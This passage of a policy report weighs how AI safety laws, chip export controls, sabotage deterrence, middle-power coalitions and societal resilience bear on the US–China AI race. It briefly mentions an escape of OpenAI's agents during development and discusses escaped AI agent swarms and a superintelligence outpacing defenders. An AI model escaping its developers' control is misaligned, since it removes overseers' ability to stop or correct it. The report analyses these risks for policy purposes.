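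SB 53 lets a developer publish its safety report on the day it releases the model, so it imposes no waiting period. A month of compulsory testing would delay each model's public release by a month. If the public lead over China is three months, it would fall to two. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, as long as researchers could use each model internally while the evaluators worked.

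If developers had to stop using the model internally during the test, each month of testing could also delay the model's successor. Over six generations, the delays could add up to six months (author's own calculation). That is twice the three-month gap and equal to the lower end of Wang's estimate of the American lead. The warning about losing the race is therefore a fairly weak argument against laws on disclosure and release, but a much stronger one against a law that stops research for months at a time.

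Experience so far supports this. METR found that Anthropic doubled its pace of development in a year. EU duties applied to the company throughout that year, and SB 53 applied for most of it. Both laws may have burdened Anthropic, but they clearly did not slow it drastically. Testing would also not reduce the much larger American lead in compute, and it would apply to Chinese models sold in the United States.

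The rules that least weaken a state's position in the AI race also do little about accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. California can at least learn of a possible problem from the summaries of internal risks it receives, but nobody in its government can order a company to stop.

Even so, binding law gives companies duties where states would otherwise rely on their goodwill, at least in part, and it helps later cooperation between states. A president who promised China a limit on training runs would need legal power to see what American developers were doing and to stop a run that broke the limit. Officials who had spent several years testing models at home would also know what to ask for in a treaty.

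### Keeping a lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since extended the controls to more chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead and wants Congress to tighten them. The administration has also pursued a competing aim. Werbach quotes its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan on "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. Selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies serves that aim but reduces the American lead in compute.

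Smuggling reduces it too, though nobody knows by how much. In a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each of those 140,000 chips was as powerful as an H100, together they would have about 1.7 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site (author's own calculation).

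The cases that prosecutors have proved or described are smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or a little over 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips now seemed to be happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Smuggling on the scale of the middle estimate would matter a great deal to a single Chinese developer, but the United States still has several times as much compute as China.

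#### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

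These controls could help later cooperation, because a licensing office would give Beijing a way to restrict the most dangerous open-weight models, as a ban on AI-made biological weapons would require. But Beijing could also use the office to withhold technology in retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Governments can therefore use export controls as concessions, which gives each one a reason to impose more of them before it negotiates.

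#### Does a lead buy time?

Amodei has said he would accept a pause that was verifiable and truly global, but thinks one is unlikely. Newsweek reports that he instead proposes that democracies slow down under strong regulation while chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing".

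If the controls work, they could give American developers more time to slow down without losing their lead. With a six-month lead, developers that slowed by 25% could gain six extra months before a rival at normal speed caught up. If the controls slowed the rival by 15%, the gap would shrink by only a tenth of a month each month, so the lead would last 60 months and the developers would gain 15 (author's own calculation). That is within the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, and it would not require China's agreement.

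One argument for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe without endorsing, is that research on controlling AI advances mostly when researchers have more capable systems to study. If so, a country with a lead should wait until late in the race to pause development and use that lead for research, because the models are most informative then. But it would have to pause just when continuing looked most rewarding.

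China has little reason to believe that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a country that is racing has two priorities: to avoid slowing itself down and to try to slow down its competitors. The United States currently has both. Amodei himself writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. An official in Beijing who believed this would want to build chips at home, steal model weights and accept more risk to avoid being on the losing side.

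A binding American limit on frontier development would make the promise of caution more believable. Without such a limit, companies can use the time gained through chip controls to work on safety or to get further ahead. The controls therefore do little to reduce dependence on company goodwill.

Export controls both help and hinder verification. Tracking chips to stop smuggling produces the kind of registry an AI agreement would need. But the more China relies on its own chips, the less useful Nvidia's sales records and checks built into American hardware are to foreign inspectors.

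### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state appeared close to building AI that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference and, if that failed, attack data centres openly. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying to build such AI.

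The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. A state using sabotage would instead have to act before its rival had done any harm, because it might be unable to respond once the rival had a decisive advantage.

In the race model, deterrence depends heavily on detection, and the threat of sabotage would be better at preventing a race than at stopping one. With a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 by racing against a cautious rival. If sabotage would lower its payoff by another 20, a chance of sabotage above 30% is enough to deter it. But if its rival is already racing, the country gains 16 by joining in, and the chance has to be above 80% (author's own calculation).

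Supporters can reply that this partly describes the world as it is. Powerful states already spy on one another's AI projects and have the means to disrupt them, so they may as well make the rules explicit. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities and agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, to make disputes less likely to end in war.

#### What would a government be looking for?

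States can easily see a large data centre without knowing what it is for. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a breakthrough that needs little compute, or see a threat where none exists.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a real bid for dominance in a given year. Suppose also that spies detect 90% of real bids, but wrongly report a bid in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of their warnings would be correct (author's own calculation). A government that attacked after every warning would usually attack a country that was not making a bid for dominance.

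It is also hard to say where the red line should be. AI development consists of many small improvements, each only slightly more alarming than the last, rather than a single clear event like a missile launch. Even full recursive self-improvement is not an obvious limit, because AI already helps to build its successors. If Washington and Beijing drew the line in different places, one could cross the other's without knowing it.

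#### What happens after an attack?

Sabotage might only cause a delay, since a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere. It could also drive the work into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. An AI project, especially a small one, could be easier to conceal than a reactor.

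China and the United States could each respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not do against Israel. Data centres also run banks, hospitals and phone networks, so an attack on one might look like the start of a wider war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, and consider it most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They also list "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to racing. These views are compatible if the measures are limited and both sides understand them, but secret sabotage plans usually meet neither condition.

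Fear of sabotage could help cooperation by making states more willing to accept inspections. A government might open a data centre to inspectors to avoid an attack, but it might equally move the data centre underground and refuse to discuss it. Deterrence would also do little to prevent ordinary carelessness by companies, because no state is likely to risk a war over a weak filter or a skipped test.

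### What can the middle powers do?

Countries outside the two superpowers control important parts of the supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. In theory, these countries could refuse to supply developers that ignored a common safety standard.

In practice, several of them rely on the United States for their defence, so they would find it hard to deny chips to American companies. China can also retaliate against states that confront it. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's products, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

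Controlling access to customers is a more practical form of pressure. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada all demanded the same safety test, a developer would have to pass it or give up a large share of its sales. One shared test would also cost companies less than five different ones. But a developer could keep a model out of those markets and still use it internally to build the next one, so the coalition would have more influence over what its citizens use than over how fast the most advanced models improve.

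Amodei proposes a different coalition, led by democracies and including the United States. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend one another against AI attacks. Other countries could join if they met the standards, and he hopes all of them eventually would. The coalition would give the middle powers better access to AI, and its compatible rules would make countries less reliant on company goodwill. But China would probably see it as one of the "exclusive groups" that its own governance initiative opposes. A group that started with safety testing and let Chinese scientists take part would be easier to widen later than one that started with a technology embargo.

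### Preparing for failure

Resilience means limiting the damage from a dangerous AI system, no matter who builds it, and it requires no trust in the builder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and repairing the damage. To counter AI-assisted theft, for example, a bank could delay large transfers to new accounts, train its software to detect fake voices, and compensate victims quickly.

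The time states have to prepare depends partly on how long a dangerous ability stays with a few closely watched companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". If a closed model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws, defenders may have about four months to use it before anyone can download an open-weight model that is similarly good.

That may be long enough to repair widely used software if its makers get early access, although many hospitals and small businesses install updates slowly. It is far too short to develop a new medicine. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and warns that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Before a model with the relevant abilities existed, governments would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor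 sewage for new diseases and stockpile good masks.

These measures would also help against natural epidemics and human hackers, so they are worth having even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. They also don't threaten other countries. China loses nothing if American hospitals become harder to hack, and the two countries could share methods for detecting a new virus without revealing how to train a better model. Like better company controls, these measures might make a government slightly more willing to race because it expects smaller losses, but leaving people unprotected to deter their leaders from racing would be a poor strategy.

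Resilience works much better against misuse than against loss of control. A patched computer network could slow down a swarm of escaped AI agents about as capable as today's, giving engineers time to shut them down. It would offer far less protection from a superintelligence that could find flaws faster than people could fix them.
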